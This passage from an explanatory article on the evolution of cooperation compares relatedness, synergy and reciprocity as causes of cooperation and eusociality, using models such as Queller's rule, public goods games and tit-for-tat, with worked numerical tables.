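where k depends on m. It is 2 when a single worker is enough to help the queen, 9 when it takes two, and 28 when it takes three. With the rates that Nowak and colleagues used in their main example (b₀ = 0.5, d₀ = 0.1 and d = 0.01), this gives:

| Workers needed before the queen benefits | Birth rate that must be exceeded | Multiple of the solitary rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.82 | 1.6 |
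| **2** | 3.69 | 7.4 |
| **3** | 11.48 | 23 |

These figures leave out crowding and the deaths of workers. Even without these factors, q must lie within a certain range, since a colony whose daughters all stay founds no new colonies. Nowak and colleagues concluded that eusociality is hard to evolve, although in a version with sexual reproduction it was easier to maintain once common.

They also concluded that relatedness is a consequence of eusociality, since colonies grow when daughters stay with their mothers. Family groups might speed up the spread of a gene for helping, but they saw the cause as the advantage of a defensible nest. This is close to Jaffe's view that the gains from cooperation drive it.

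But every daughter in the asexual model was genetically identical to her mother, so relatedness was always 1. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, accepted the model's equations and added a way to vary relatedness. They placed each daughter with her own mother with probability r, and otherwise with a random mother, before she decided whether to stay. The lower r was, the more the workers had to raise the queen's birth rate before helping could spread. At r = 0, even a birth rate of 500, a thousand times the solitary rate, was not enough.

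The reason is the same as in the donation game. If daughters end up with random mothers, queens who carry the gene for helping get no more help than queens who lack it. Only carriers give up reproduction, so the gene declines however productive the helped queens become. Unlike in Montoreano and Jaffe's simulation, the gain here ranged very widely and relatedness went down to zero. No gain made up for the loss of relatedness.

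The result depends on whose genes control whether daughters stay in the nest. When Liao and colleagues let the queen's genes control this, eusociality evolved more easily the less closely related the daughters in her nest were to her, and it evolved even at r = 0. A queen who turns strangers' daughters into workers gets their help without losing any of her own descendants. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, took this to mean that relatedness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for eusociality, the phrase that Corning and Jaffe had used. That is true of the colony as a whole. But in this version the gene benefits the queen that carries it and the workers have no choice, so the model explains forced labour, not voluntary helping.

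Nowak and Allen further objected that the mixing is unrealistic. With r below 0.5, most of the young would have to grow up in other mothers' nests, whereas a review cited by Liao and colleagues reports that three species lay at most 15 per cent of their eggs in others' nests. Nowak and Allen also objected that only a few species became eusocial, although thousands feed their young in a nest as the model assumes, all with the same relatedness between mother and offspring. Relatedness therefore cannot explain why some of these species became eusocial and others did not.

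Their opponents, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), agreed with the second point in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, but replied that if relatedness is constant, only costs and benefits can make a difference, and vice versa. The same caution applies to Jaffe's ranking. As for realism, groups with low relatedness can form in many ways besides swapping eggs, and the argument about random mothers does not depend on how they form.

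Each worker's share of the gain mattered as well as its total size. In the main example of Nowak and colleagues, the first worker contributes nothing and the second raises the queen's birth rate to its maximum, so the gain depends on both. Eusociality then required an eightfold increase in the birth rate. Liao and colleagues kept the same maximum but let the first worker provide half of the improvement, and a threefold increase was enough. The interaction between workers had made eusociality harder to evolve because a new colony starts with one worker. She gives up her own offspring without benefiting the colony until a second worker joins, much as the first cooperators in a stag hunt gain nothing until enough others cooperate.

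### Helpers who are less productive than their mothers

Avila and Fromhage (2015), in *No Synergy Needed*, found that sterile helpers can evolve without synergy. They count a colony of n individuals as synergistic only if its breeder has more than n times the lifetime reproductive success of a solitary breeder. In their simulations, daughters either left to breed or stayed as sterile helpers. Helpers could evolve even when they were much worse at raising young than their mothers. This happened most readily when nest sites were scarce.

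One set of their values shows why. A breeder produces two young per unit of time, one of each sex, and lives for ten units on average, so she produces 20 young. In a stable population, only one of her ten daughters will find a nest site and replace her. A daughter who leaves therefore has a one in ten chance of producing 20 young, or an average of 2. If she stayed and was only half as productive as her mother, she would add one sibling per unit of time while both of them lived. That is five units on average, so she would raise 5 extra siblings. If her parents mated only with each other, these siblings would be as closely related to her as her own young, so she would pass on more of her genes by staying.

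The colony's output per head still falls. A mother with three such helpers produces 2.5 times as many young as she would alone, or about 0.6 times as many per colony member. The helper's benefit-to-cost ratio is 2.5 because nest sites are so scarce that leaving is nearly worthless. The title is therefore accurate if synergy means extra output per head, but helping in the model still requires a favourable benefit-to-cost ratio. When food shortage limited births instead, helpers usually had to be more efficient, since the shortage also reduced the number of siblings they could raise.

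Avila and Fromhage also found that the scarcity of nest sites had a much larger effect than either haplodiploidy or mating with a single male. This is probably the best support for Jaffe among these models, because a factor that changes the payoffs had more effect than two that change relatedness. But relatedness varied little. In a diploid species, a second father lowers the average relatedness between siblings from 1/2 to 3/8, so a helper has to raise 1.33 siblings for each offspring she gives up, instead of just over one. Since the helpers always stayed with their own mothers, the model does not test helping among strangers.

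Helpers can also be beneficial through compounding, even if they are only as efficient as a solitary mother. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers, 2025) models a colony in which workers that hatch early in the season help to raise more workers, who raise still more before the colony switches to producing males and future queens. The colony's final output therefore rises faster than the share of daughters who stay to help.

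Di Pietro and colleagues varied both the birth rate and the number of males each queen mated with. At the birth rate they had measured in a paper wasp, a gene for helping could spread only if queens mated once and helping was confined to early in the season. At higher birth rates, it could also spread when queens mated two or three times. Within this range, a larger gain thus made up for lower relatedness, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In the model of Liao and colleagues, however, no gain was large enough once relatedness reached zero.

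### Relatives in models that credit something else

Many other models seem to show that altruism can evolve without kinship. *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery* (Kay, Keller and Lehmann, 2020) examined the most prominent ones, drawn from the first 100 Google Scholar results for "evolution of cooperation" and the first 100 for "evolution of altruism". The searches found 195 different papers, 119 of which had formal evolutionary models. Altruism evolved in 89 of these papers. Their authors credited relatedness in 46 of the 89, and in the other 43 they either denied that relatedness played a role or named another cause, such as network reciprocity or social diversity.

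In all 43, individuals reproduced and interacted locally, so those who helped each other tended to be relatives. Kay and colleagues think the vocabulary often hid this. In one typical model, a player tries to impose its strategy on a neighbour and is more likely to succeed if its payoff is higher. In biological terms, an individual dies and the offspring of a productive neighbour takes its place. Parents and offspring then live side by side and play the game with each other.

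Montoreano and Jaffe's grids work in much the same way, so it is hard to use them, or most other lattice models, to rank assortment above kinship. Removing kinship would require scattering each agent's copies across the population, which would also remove most of the assortment. The main exception is assortment in the starting population, where cooperators may be neighbours by chance. Kay and colleagues point out that this also happens in Nowak and May's early grid models, but that after the first round of copying, neighbouring cooperators are often descendants of the same individual.

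Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Kay and colleagues treat an imitated strategy like an inherited gene, so they count people who learned the same habit from one neighbour as cultural relatives. Someone who reserves "kinship" for families would call this assortment without kinship. The mathematics requires only that r be positive, which it is under either definition, but Jaffe's distinction between assortment and kinship depends on how kinship is defined.

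The survey also provides little evidence of how much relatedness contributed, because Kay and colleagues judged from each model's life cycle whether relatedness would be positive but did not calculate r, b and c. Relatedness alone does not determine whether cooperation evolves, as Nowak and colleagues illustrate with two populations, each arranged in a ring. Neighbours are equally related in both, but cooperation can evolve only in the ring where individuals die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the empty places. In the other, where each offspring replaces a random neighbour, competition between relatives cancels the benefit of having them nearby.

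A more basic limit is that the survey's conclusion covers only altruism, which Kay and colleagues define as behaviour that lowers the actor's survival or reproduction over its whole life. A gene with this effect can spread only if its carriers receive enough extra help from others, so it is unsurprising that every successful model contained some assortment. The cost in a payoff table is different from this lifetime loss, because helping that loses the actor 4 units today may bring back more later, for instance when the same partners meet again. Such helping is mutually beneficial over a lifetime rather than altruistic.

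Behaviour of this kind evolved in 28 of the 119 papers with models, and the survey does not claim that it requires relatedness. Jaffe's wasp mothers probably belong in this group, because each protects her own young whenever she guards the nest.

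## What the mathematics says about a single meeting

In 1985, David Queller published a single inequality that combines assortment, the benefit-to-cost ratio and the interaction benefit for two players who meet only once. The relative importance of these three factors changes as cooperation becomes more common, which helps to explain why the dispute over which matters most has been so hard to settle.

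### Queller's rule

In the donation game with an interaction benefit, two cooperators earn b − c + d each. A cooperator who meets a defector loses c, the defector earns b, and two defectors earn nothing. As in the derivation of Hamilton's rule, a cooperator has a cooperating partner with probability r + (1 − r)p and a defector has one with probability (1 − r)p, where p is the fraction of the population that cooperates. On average they earn:

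- Cooperator: (b + d)[r + (1 − r)p] − c
- Defector: b(1 − r)p

Cooperators earn more than defectors, and so spread, if

rb + d[r + (1 − r)p] > c

This becomes Hamilton's rule when d is zero. Defectors also receive b when they meet a cooperator, so b is weighted only by r, the amount by which a cooperator's chance of receiving b exceeds a defector's. Defectors never receive d, so d is weighted by a cooperator's full chance of receiving it.

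With b = 10 and c = 4, the rule gives these results:

| Interaction benefit (d) | Relatedness (r) | When cooperators spread |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Above 0.4 | Always |
| **6** | 0 | Once more than 67% cooperate |
| **6** | 0.1 | Once more than 44% cooperate |
| **6** | Above 0.25 | Always |

With random partners, r is zero and b drops out of the rule, so cooperation is not favoured in the donation game, however large the benefit. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) calls the underlying property "equal gains from switching": a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the partner does.

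An interaction benefit, d, can sustain cooperation among random partners only if d exceeds c, which makes the game a stag hunt. Even then, cooperators do better than defectors only once their share of the population exceeds c/d. With c = 4, this threshold is 10 per cent at d = 40 and 1 per cent at d = 400. If d is enormous, chance might push the share of cooperators in a small population over the threshold, but selection still disfavours the first few cooperators.

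### Starting cooperation and keeping it going

Queller's rule simplifies at the extremes of p. When almost everybody defects (p close to 0), cooperators spread if r(b + d) > c. When almost everybody cooperates (p close to 1), they persist if rb + d > c. The table gives the relatedness required in each case, again with b = 10 and c = 4.

| Interaction benefit (d) | To spread from rarity, r must exceed | To persist once common, r must exceed |
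|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **2** | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| **4** | 0.29 | 0 |
| **6** | 0.25 | No assortment needed |
| **20** | 0.13 | No assortment needed |

In the donation game without an interaction benefit (synergy), starting cooperation is exactly as hard as keeping it going. Adding this benefit makes both easier, but it helps much more with keeping cooperation going. A benefit of 6, for example, removes the need for assortment once cooperation is common, but only lowers the relatedness needed at the start from 0.40 to 0.25.

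The row for d = 2 shows that synergy and assortment can sustain cooperation together when neither could alone. Among random partners, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma because the interaction benefit of 2 is less than the cost of 4. Without that benefit, a relatedness of 0.25 would also be too low, because rb is only 2.5. Once nearly everybody cooperates, the two add up to 4.5, which exceeds the cost and keeps cooperation going.

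The figures for spreading from rarity assume that every carrier of the gene for cooperation always cooperates. Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, points out that this assumption makes a large difference. If the gene has low penetrance, so that only a few of its carriers cooperate, two carriers who meet will rarely both cooperate. They will almost never earn the interaction benefit while cooperation is rare, and the condition goes back to rb > c. With d = 6, this raises the required relatedness from 0.25 to 0.40.

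Cooperation can also pass the threshold without assortment, because a gene for it may have some private advantage, such as making its carriers better at finding food. Suppose this advantage is worth 5 units, d is 6 and partners meet at random. The gene spreads from the start, because 5 exceeds the cost of cooperating. Once more than 67 per cent of individuals cooperate, cooperating is beneficial even without the private advantage, so it can last even if a later mutation separates the two. If the mutation comes earlier, defectors who keep the advantage will do better than cooperators and probably take over.

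Queller made this argument in reply to dos Santos and colleagues, who had objected that such links between traits do not last. He answered that the links only have to last until cooperation is common enough. He accepted their point that a gene for cheating could get the same kind of help from a private advantage.

### What doubling each quantity does

In Hamilton's rule, doubling r has the same effect as doubling b. With the interaction benefit included, the two effects differ. The next table starts from r = 0.1, b = 10 and d = 6, and gives the left-hand side of Queller's rule, which must exceed the cost of 4.

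| | Almost nobody cooperates | Half cooperate | Almost everybody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting values** | 1.6 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| **Relatedness doubled** | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| **Benefit (b) doubled** | 2.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| **Interaction benefit (d) doubled** | 2.2 | 7.6 | 13.0 |

Doubling relatedness helps most when cooperators are rare, while doubling the interaction benefit helps most once they are common. A researcher who began every experiment with half the population cooperating would probably rank synergy first, but would rank assortment first if the same game began with only a few cooperators.

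The rule does support a version of Jaffe's ranking in which "synergy" means all the gains from cooperating and the comparison is between equal percentage changes. If b and d both rise by 10 per cent, the left-hand side rises by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent increase in r raises it by 10 per cent only if d is zero or cooperators are very rare, and by less otherwise. Synergy in this sense is therefore never weaker than assortment in this model, and is often stronger.

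That claim is much narrower than Jaffe's, though, because it covers only small changes from a given starting point. In nature, r may vary far more than the gains do. Percentage changes in r also mean little when r is near zero. Among random partners, raising r from 0 to 0.25 can start cooperation when d = 6, but that increase can't be expressed as a percentage because it starts from zero.

### When cooperators share in what they produce

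A cooperator in the donation game gets nothing back from its own help, whereas many biological products also benefit their producer. For example, a yeast cell that secretes a digestive enzyme feeds both itself and its neighbours.

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, model this with random groups of N individuals. The first cooperator in a group produces a benefit b, which all N members share equally, and each further cooperator adds w times as much as the one before. Every cooperator loses c. They call the effect synergy when w is above 1, so that each contribution adds more than the last, and discounting when w is below 1, so that each adds less.

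The outcome depends on whether a contributor's own share of what it adds exceeds the cost of contributing. This share is b/N for the first contributor in a group and b/N multiplied by w^(N − 1) for the last. The examples below use groups of five and a cost of 4.

| Example | Each member's share of the successive contributions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **b = 10, w = 1** | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Defectors take over |
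| **b = 10, w = 1.5** | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8, 10.1 | Cooperators take over if they start above 38%; otherwise defectors do |
| **b = 40, w = 0.5** | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | The two types coexist, with 32% cooperators |
| **b = 40, w = 1** | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Cooperators take over |

The first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups and the second is a stag hunt. The third is a snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the last example, a player does better by contributing, whatever the others do.

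When b is 40, cooperation starts without any assortment or increase in returns. This is probably the best theoretical support for Jaffe's view that the gains alone can drive cooperation. A lone contributor gives up 4 and gets back 8, so it does better than members of groups where nobody contributes. Defectors in its own group do better still, but contributing still spreads as long as groups form at random and most contain no contributors.

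A lone contributor comes out ahead only if the gain is large relative to the size of the group. At b = 40 and c = 4, it benefits in groups of up to nine but only breaks even in a group of ten. The argument does not apply to Montoreano and Jaffe's simulation, where all the benefit of a helpful act went to a neighbour.

Synergy in the narrower sense, where w is above 1, again does not help the first cooperator, because b/N does not depend on w. It affects payoffs only when several members contribute. Discounting can make contributing worthwhile only when few others contribute, which keeps both cooperators and defectors in the population.

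Many group tasks have a threshold, as when a minimum number of animals must join a hunt or raise an alarm. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games*, found that cooperators and defectors can coexist in such tasks without relatedness or repeated meetings. Suppose each contributor loses 4 points, and every member of a group of five gains 20 points if at least three contribute. A member's contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four contribute, so it is worth making if the chance of this exceeds 4/20, or 20 per cent.

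In random groups, the chance is high enough when cooperators make up between 24 and 76 per cent of the population. Below 24 per cent, groups rarely reach the threshold, and cooperators die out. Above 76 per cent, the others usually manage without another contributor, so defectors become more common. A population that starts with more than 24 per cent cooperators therefore settles at about 76 per cent.

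If a single contributor were enough, cooperators would spread even when rare and settle at 33 per cent. Cooperators and defectors can therefore coexist without assortment, but whether cooperation can start without it depends on whether the first contributor can accomplish anything alone.

According to Archetti and Scheuring's later review, *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, cooperation requires assortment if each contribution adds the same amount and brings its contributor less than the contributor gives up, but in most social species the returns are not linear. With Yu, they argued in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* (2020) that cooperation with non-linear returns can persist without assortment or punishment. The threshold example is consistent with their claim about persistence, but it also shows why a stable mixture of cooperators and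 defectors is poor evidence of how the cooperation began.

### How the effect of relatedness depends on who benefits

Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, added relatedness to group games of this sort. They use a scaled relatedness, κ (kappa), which also takes account of competition between neighbours. If the whole group shares the benefit, relatedness has the same effect as lowering the cost from c to

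c / [1 + κ(N − 1)]

In the stag hunt above, with b = 10 and w = 1.5, a κ of 0.1 lowers the effective cost from 4 to about 2.9 and the share of cooperators needed at the start from 38 to 19 per cent. If κ exceeds 0.25, the effective cost falls below 2, the first contributor's own share, and cooperation can spread even when it starts out rare. Fairly low relatedness can have a large effect in a group because a contribution helps several relatives at once.

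The effect is different when only some members of the group benefit. Peña and colleagues compared three cases in which helping costs too much to evolve among unrelated individuals. The last column gives the κ needed for any helping to be stable in their example. Groups in that example had 20 members, the cost of helping was 3.5 times the benefit one helper gives each recipient, and each further helper added 70 per cent as much as the one before.

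| Who benefits | Example | Can relatedness start helping? | Can it keep everybody helping? | κ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The whole group** | Digestive enzymes | Yes | Yes | 0.13 |
| **Only those who do not help** | Sterile insect workers | Yes | No | 0.19 |
| **Only those who help** | Collective hunting | No | Yes | 0.70 |

If every insect were a sterile worker, there would be no queen to help, so this kind of helping cannot become universal. Collective hunting, by contrast, is hard to start, because the first hunter's relatives do not hunt and so get nothing from its efforts, however closely related they are.

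With b = 0, d = 20 and c = 4, Queller's rule allows hunting to spread from rarity if r exceeds 0.2. Peña and colleagues get a "No" for hunting because they assume that mutations only slightly change the probability of helping, so even relatives who carry the same mutation hardly ever hunt together at first. Queller described the same problem for genes with low penetrance. A mutation that made every carrier hunt all the time could spread, but if behaviour evolves by small steps, synergy looks even less important for starting cooperation.

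A single d can also hide two opposite kinds of synergy. Some *Salmonella* bacteria burst and release substances that inflame the host's gut. The inflammation removes competing microbes and appears to increase faster than the amount released, so the returns to scale are positive. But only the bacteria that do not burst benefit, so bursting becomes less useful as it becomes more common. Peña and colleagues found that when both effects are present and relatedness is high enough, a population may have two stable states, one with no helpers and one with a mixture of helpers and non-helpers. Queller's two-player rule cannot produce this pattern.

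### Whether synergy is a separate cause

Biologists disagree about whether to give synergy a term of its own, as Queller's rule does, or to fold it into the b and c of Hamilton's rule. The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes the case for separate terms. He starts from a statistical model of an individual's fitness, which can include the effect of its own behaviour, the effect of its partner's behaviour, and the effects of combinations or powers of the two. Each social effect has its own benefit and its own measure of relatedness:

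r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ + … > c

If a partner's help has the same effect whatever the recipient does, only the r₀₁b₀₁ term remains and the rule is Hamilton's. Adding an effect of joint cooperation gives Queller's rule, where b₁₁ is the interaction benefit d and r₁₁ is r + (1 − r)p. Hamilton's rule is a special case of Queller's, and both are special cases of van Veelen's.

To keep Hamilton's two-term form, researchers usually fit a linear regression to the payoffs, which divides d between b and c. Here is the result for the running example, with r = 0.1 and d = 6.

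| Share of cooperators | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near 0%** | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| **44%** | 12.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Near 100%** | 15.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The rule still gives the correct direction of selection at every frequency, and its two sides are equal at the same threshold of 44 per cent. But the fitted cost falls as cooperation spreads and eventually becomes negative, although the actual cost of cooperating is always 4 units. Van Veelen considers such shifts in the fitted values a sign that the statistical model has left something out.

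He supports this with an analogy. Even a rule with no social term would correctly predict the direction of selection if its one number included the effects of everything partners do. Biologists do not describe altruism that way because it would hide why altruism spreads, and he argues that they should not hide synergy inside b and c for the same reason.

Queller takes the milder view that folding synergy in is legitimate and sometimes useful, but tends to obscure the dependence on frequency. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's paper, Allen (2025) sees the extra terms as more realistic but adds that the method does not predict the outcome of selection. Like the older regression method, it describes a change that the researcher must already know.

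Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the two-term version. They use the same payoffs b, c and d, and assume that the game has only a weak effect on reproduction. With complete mixing, their condition for cooperation to be the more common behaviour in the long run is

r(b + d/2) > c − d/2

Half of the interaction benefit reduces the actor's cost and half adds to the recipient's gain. They deny that this division is arbitrary, since the two sides of the condition correspond to regression coefficients, and call it a "pleasingly simple procedure". Splitting the benefit also keeps inclusive fitness a property of one individual, which is harder if a joint payoff belongs to neither the actor nor the recipient.

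With b = 10, c = 4 and d = 6, Wild and West's condition requires r to exceed 0.08, whereas cooperation can spread from rarity only if r exceeds 0.25. Their condition is the same as Queller's rule with half the population cooperating, so it holds whenever the threshold for cooperation is below 50 per cent. At r = 0.1 the threshold is 44 per cent, so cooperation would be the more common behaviour in the long run. Selection would still oppose the first few cooperators, however, and they would presumably need luck to pass the threshold.

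The two sides disagree less than it seems about how to write the rule, since both versions correctly predict the direction of selection in the game above. Van Veelen's version is more useful for testing Jaffe's ranking because b, c and d keep the same values as cooperation spreads. But giving synergy its own term does not isolate its contribution. When cooperators are rare and r is 0.25, the left-hand side of Queller's rule is 4, with 2.5 from rb and 1.5 from rd. The 1.5 would disappear if either relatedness or synergy were zero, so it makes no sense to divide it between them.

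The boundary between synergy and assortment can be unclear. *Evolving synergetic interactions* (Wu, Arranz and colleagues, 2016) models small groups whose members interact only in pairs, with the payoffs from these interactions added together. The groups break up at rates that depend on who is in them. An individual's total payoff from a group therefore depends on how long the group lasts as well as on the individual's payoff in each round, which can create synergy that is absent from the pairwise game.

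Suppose the members of a group of three play the donation game with each other, with b = 10 and c = 4, and that groups of three cooperators last four rounds while all other groups last one. Each member of a group of three cooperators earns 12 per round, or 48 in total. A defector with two cooperating companions earns 20. If groups change much faster than strategies do, as Wu and colleagues assume, cooperators do better than defectors once they exceed about 47 per cent of the population.

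Two researchers could describe the same population differently and both be correct. One who measured only the total earnings from each group would find a large interaction benefit, while one who recorded how long individuals stayed together would find assortment, meaning that cooperators spend more of their time with other cooperators.

### When relatives compete with each other

So far, higher relatedness has always helped cooperation. But relatives often live close together because they stay near where they were born, so they also compete for the same food and nest sites. If help lets a neighbour raise more young, those young may displace the helper's other relatives.

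Peña and colleagues' κ takes this into account, and they give a formula for it in a population divided into groups with some migration between them. If all adults die after breeding, κ is zero whatever the migration rate. Less migration makes group members more closely related, but it also makes their competition more local, and the two effects cancel exactly. If some adults survive to the next season, κ is positive. In groups of four adults with a 10 per cent migration rate and a 50 per cent survival rate, κ is about 0.10, so in the donation game the benefit would have to be nearly ten times the cost for selection to favour cooperation.

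Wild and West found that less mixing can make cooperation less common. In their full condition, local competition adds to the actor's cost and reduces the recipient's benefit. With b = 10, c = 4 and d = 6, the relatedness required for cooperation rises from 0.08 under complete mixing to 0.40 when the mixing parameter is one half, and to 0.84 when it is one tenth. As mixing approaches zero, the required relatedness approaches 1, whatever the values of b and d.

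Less mixing also makes partners more closely related, so the net effect depends on whether relatedness rises faster than the requirement. In Wild and West's simulations it did not, and competition outweighed the advantage of interacting with relatives. Synergy does not solve this problem, because the competition grows with the total gain from cooperating, b − c + d.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, reached a conclusion more favourable to networks. Ohtsuki and colleagues had found that cooperation can spread if a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, but not if each new offspring replaces a random neighbour. Zukewich and colleagues combined the two processes in varying proportions, in a two-player version of the game Hauert and colleagues had used. A network made cooperation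 easier whenever the mixture included some competition to fill gaps. When every offspring replaced a random neighbour, the network made no difference, which they explain as competition between relatives cancelling the benefit of helping them. Under weak selection, a network never made cooperation harder than in a well-mixed population.

The two studies use different population models, so they do not directly contradict each other, and κ allows for both results. κ is positive if cooperators meet each other more often than by chance but compete fairly widely. It can be negative if competition is very local, for example when the young compete for food before they leave home. Relatedness may therefore favour helping much more in one species than in another, even if r is 0.25 in both, and in one of them living among relatives may even disfavour helping.

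## What repetition adds in theory

Repetition creates an interaction benefit (d) even when every round is an ordinary donation game. Over n rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn n(b − c) each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector helps once, gets nothing back and stops, so it loses c and the defector gains b, exactly as in a single meeting. Only the payoff for mutual cooperation differs from the single game, and it is higher by

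d = (n − 1)(b − c)

With b = 10, c = 4 and five rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, compared with 6 in a single round, so d is 24. The thresholds from Queller's rule then apply to the whole relationship. Among random partners, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection if it makes up more than c/d of the population. It can spread when rare if relatedness (r) exceeds c/(b + d).

| Rounds | Interaction benefit (d) | Share needed among random partners | Relatedness needed to spread from rarity |
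|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | Never enough | 0.40 |
| **2** | 6 | 67% | 0.25 |
| **5** | 24 | 17% | 0.12 |
| **10** | 54 | 7% | 0.06 |
| **100** | 594 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

Longer relationships make both requirements very small, but the relatedness in the last column never reaches zero, because a lone tit-for-tat player still loses 4 units to every defector it meets.

Repetition also makes the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) matter among random partners, whereas b drops out of the rule for a single meeting. Over five rounds, lowering the cost from 4 to 1 raises d from 24 to 36 and cuts the share that tit-for-tat needs to beat defection from 17 to 3 per cent. At a cost of 9, d is only 4, and tit-for-tat loses at any share. It could win only if there were at least 11 rounds. This supports Jaffe better than his simulation with Montoreano does, because the agents in that simulation could not stop helping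 a neighbour who gave nothing. If players remember what their partners did, large gains can sustain cooperation among random partners, but they cannot start it.

Whether this counts as synergy depends on the unit of measurement, because the interaction benefit is zero in a single round and 24 over a whole relationship. The players produce nothing jointly in either case. They earn more together because they keep helping each other, whereas they stop helping defectors.

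In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton argued that reciprocators can get started when they are few if they form a cluster, with each having at least a small part of its dealings with the others. Suppose a member has 100 partners, 12 of them in the cluster, and plays five rounds with each. It earns 360 from the 12 and loses 352 to the other 88, which leaves it slightly ahead of the defectors, who earn almost nothing from one another. Relatives who live close together could form such a cluster, but so could any individuals who meet often enough.

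Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players by clustering. They already earn less than the tit-for-tat players, and clustering lowers their earnings further because defectors earn nothing from each other.

### Relatedness and responsiveness together

Tit-for-tat players always copy their partners, which real animals presumably do not. Van Cleve and Akçay (2014), in *Pathways to social evolution*, treat reciprocity as a matter of degree. Each individual has an inclination to cooperate or to defect. It also has a responsiveness, ρ (rho), which is the probability that it copies its partner's last move instead of following its inclination. The same two individuals play the donation game a very large number of times. If everybody has the same ρ, cooperators spread when

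b/c > (1 + rρ) / (r + ρ)

This condition reduces to Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/r, when there is no responsiveness, and to b/c > 1/ρ when there is no relatedness. In the running example, b/c is 2.5. Relatedness of r = 0.25 or responsiveness of ρ = 0.25 alone would require a ratio above 4, but together they require only a ratio above 2.125, so cooperation spreads.

Responsiveness works by changing the payoffs when a cooperator meets a defector. Without it, the cooperator loses 4 units per round and the defector gains 10. If each copies the other a quarter of the time, the cooperator sometimes withholds help and the defector sometimes gives it, so the cooperator's average loss falls to 1.2 and the defector's average gain falls to 7.2. When partners are random, cooperators still earn 1.2 less than defectors, whatever the share of cooperators in the population, but they now earn more than defectors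 if relatedness exceeds 1/6. Without responsiveness, relatedness would have to exceed 0.4.

The two effects overlap a little. Two cooperators always cooperate and two defectors never do, so copying makes no difference between partners of the same type, and relatedness makes such pairs more common. If r and ρ added up, a ratio of 2 would be enough, rather than 2.125. Van Cleve and Akçay use this overlap to correct Queller, who had added relatedness and responsiveness together, and Fletcher and Doebeli, who had treated both as forms of assortment without separating what each contributes.

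This gives no basis for ranking relatedness and responsiveness as separate causes, because r and ρ enter the formula in the same way. Dividing the credit between them doesn't work either. When both are 0.25 and b/c is 2.5, an experimenter who removed either one would find cooperation collapsing and might call that one essential. Vampire bats share food with both relatives and non-relatives, and many cooperatively breeding birds and fish help kin but may also evict members who do not help. Researchers studying such a species in the field could easily credit whichever of the two they measured.

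The formula assumes that defectors are responsive too, so a lone cooperator among them gets some of its help back. Cooperation therefore seems able to start without any relatedness if ρ exceeds 0.4, however rare cooperators are. Van Cleve and Akçay also derive a more general condition that lets the two types differ in responsiveness. If only cooperators respond, with r and ρ still at 0.25, the first few need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 3.25 to spread. At a ratio of 2.5, they decline unless they already make up more than two thirds of the population. So cooperation can start without relatedness in a population that already has reciprocity, but the formula doesn't explain how that reciprocity arose.

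Marshall and Rowe found in 2003 that selection for retaliating against an exploiter weakens as relatedness rises. Van Cleve and Akçay do not find that relatedness weakens reciprocity overall, because their ρ covers every kind of copying, and relatedness strengthens selection for copying a partner's cooperation.

*Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) reports a stronger conflict in repeated games where players have unequal costs and benefits. In an intermediate range of relatedness, cooperation became harder to sustain by reciprocity as relatedness increased. In a medium-high range, full cooperation was impossible. Players with lower costs of helping could also end up with lower payoffs than group mates with higher costs.

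The donation game suggests how kinship might undermine reciprocity. Suppose receiving help is worth 10 to either player, and giving it costs the first player 4 and the second 9. If they are unrelated, both prefer mutual help to none, and each can threaten to stop helping. If they are full siblings, with a relatedness of one half, the first gains by helping no matter what the second does, because half of 10 is more than 4. This makes the first player's threat to stop hard to believe. The second has no such reason to help, because half of 10 is less than 9, and can accept help without returning it.

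### Why reciprocity is unstable alone

A population of tit-for-tat players can resist defectors for a while, but it cannot keep out mutants that cooperate unconditionally. When nobody defects, both types always cooperate and earn the same, so the mutants' share drifts up and down by chance. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that this drift eventually lets defectors invade. Over five rounds, a defector earns 10 from a tit-for-tat partner but 50 from an unconditional cooperator. The residents earn 30 each, so defectors earn more than residents once unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population.

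Mistakes cause further trouble. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and their average earnings fall from 6 to 3 per round. The 2016 paper remedies this with a player that notices its own mistake and then does the opposite of its partner's last move for a time. Two such players return to mutual cooperation within a few rounds. The same habit should also hold back the drift, because it makes the player defect against an unconditional cooperator.

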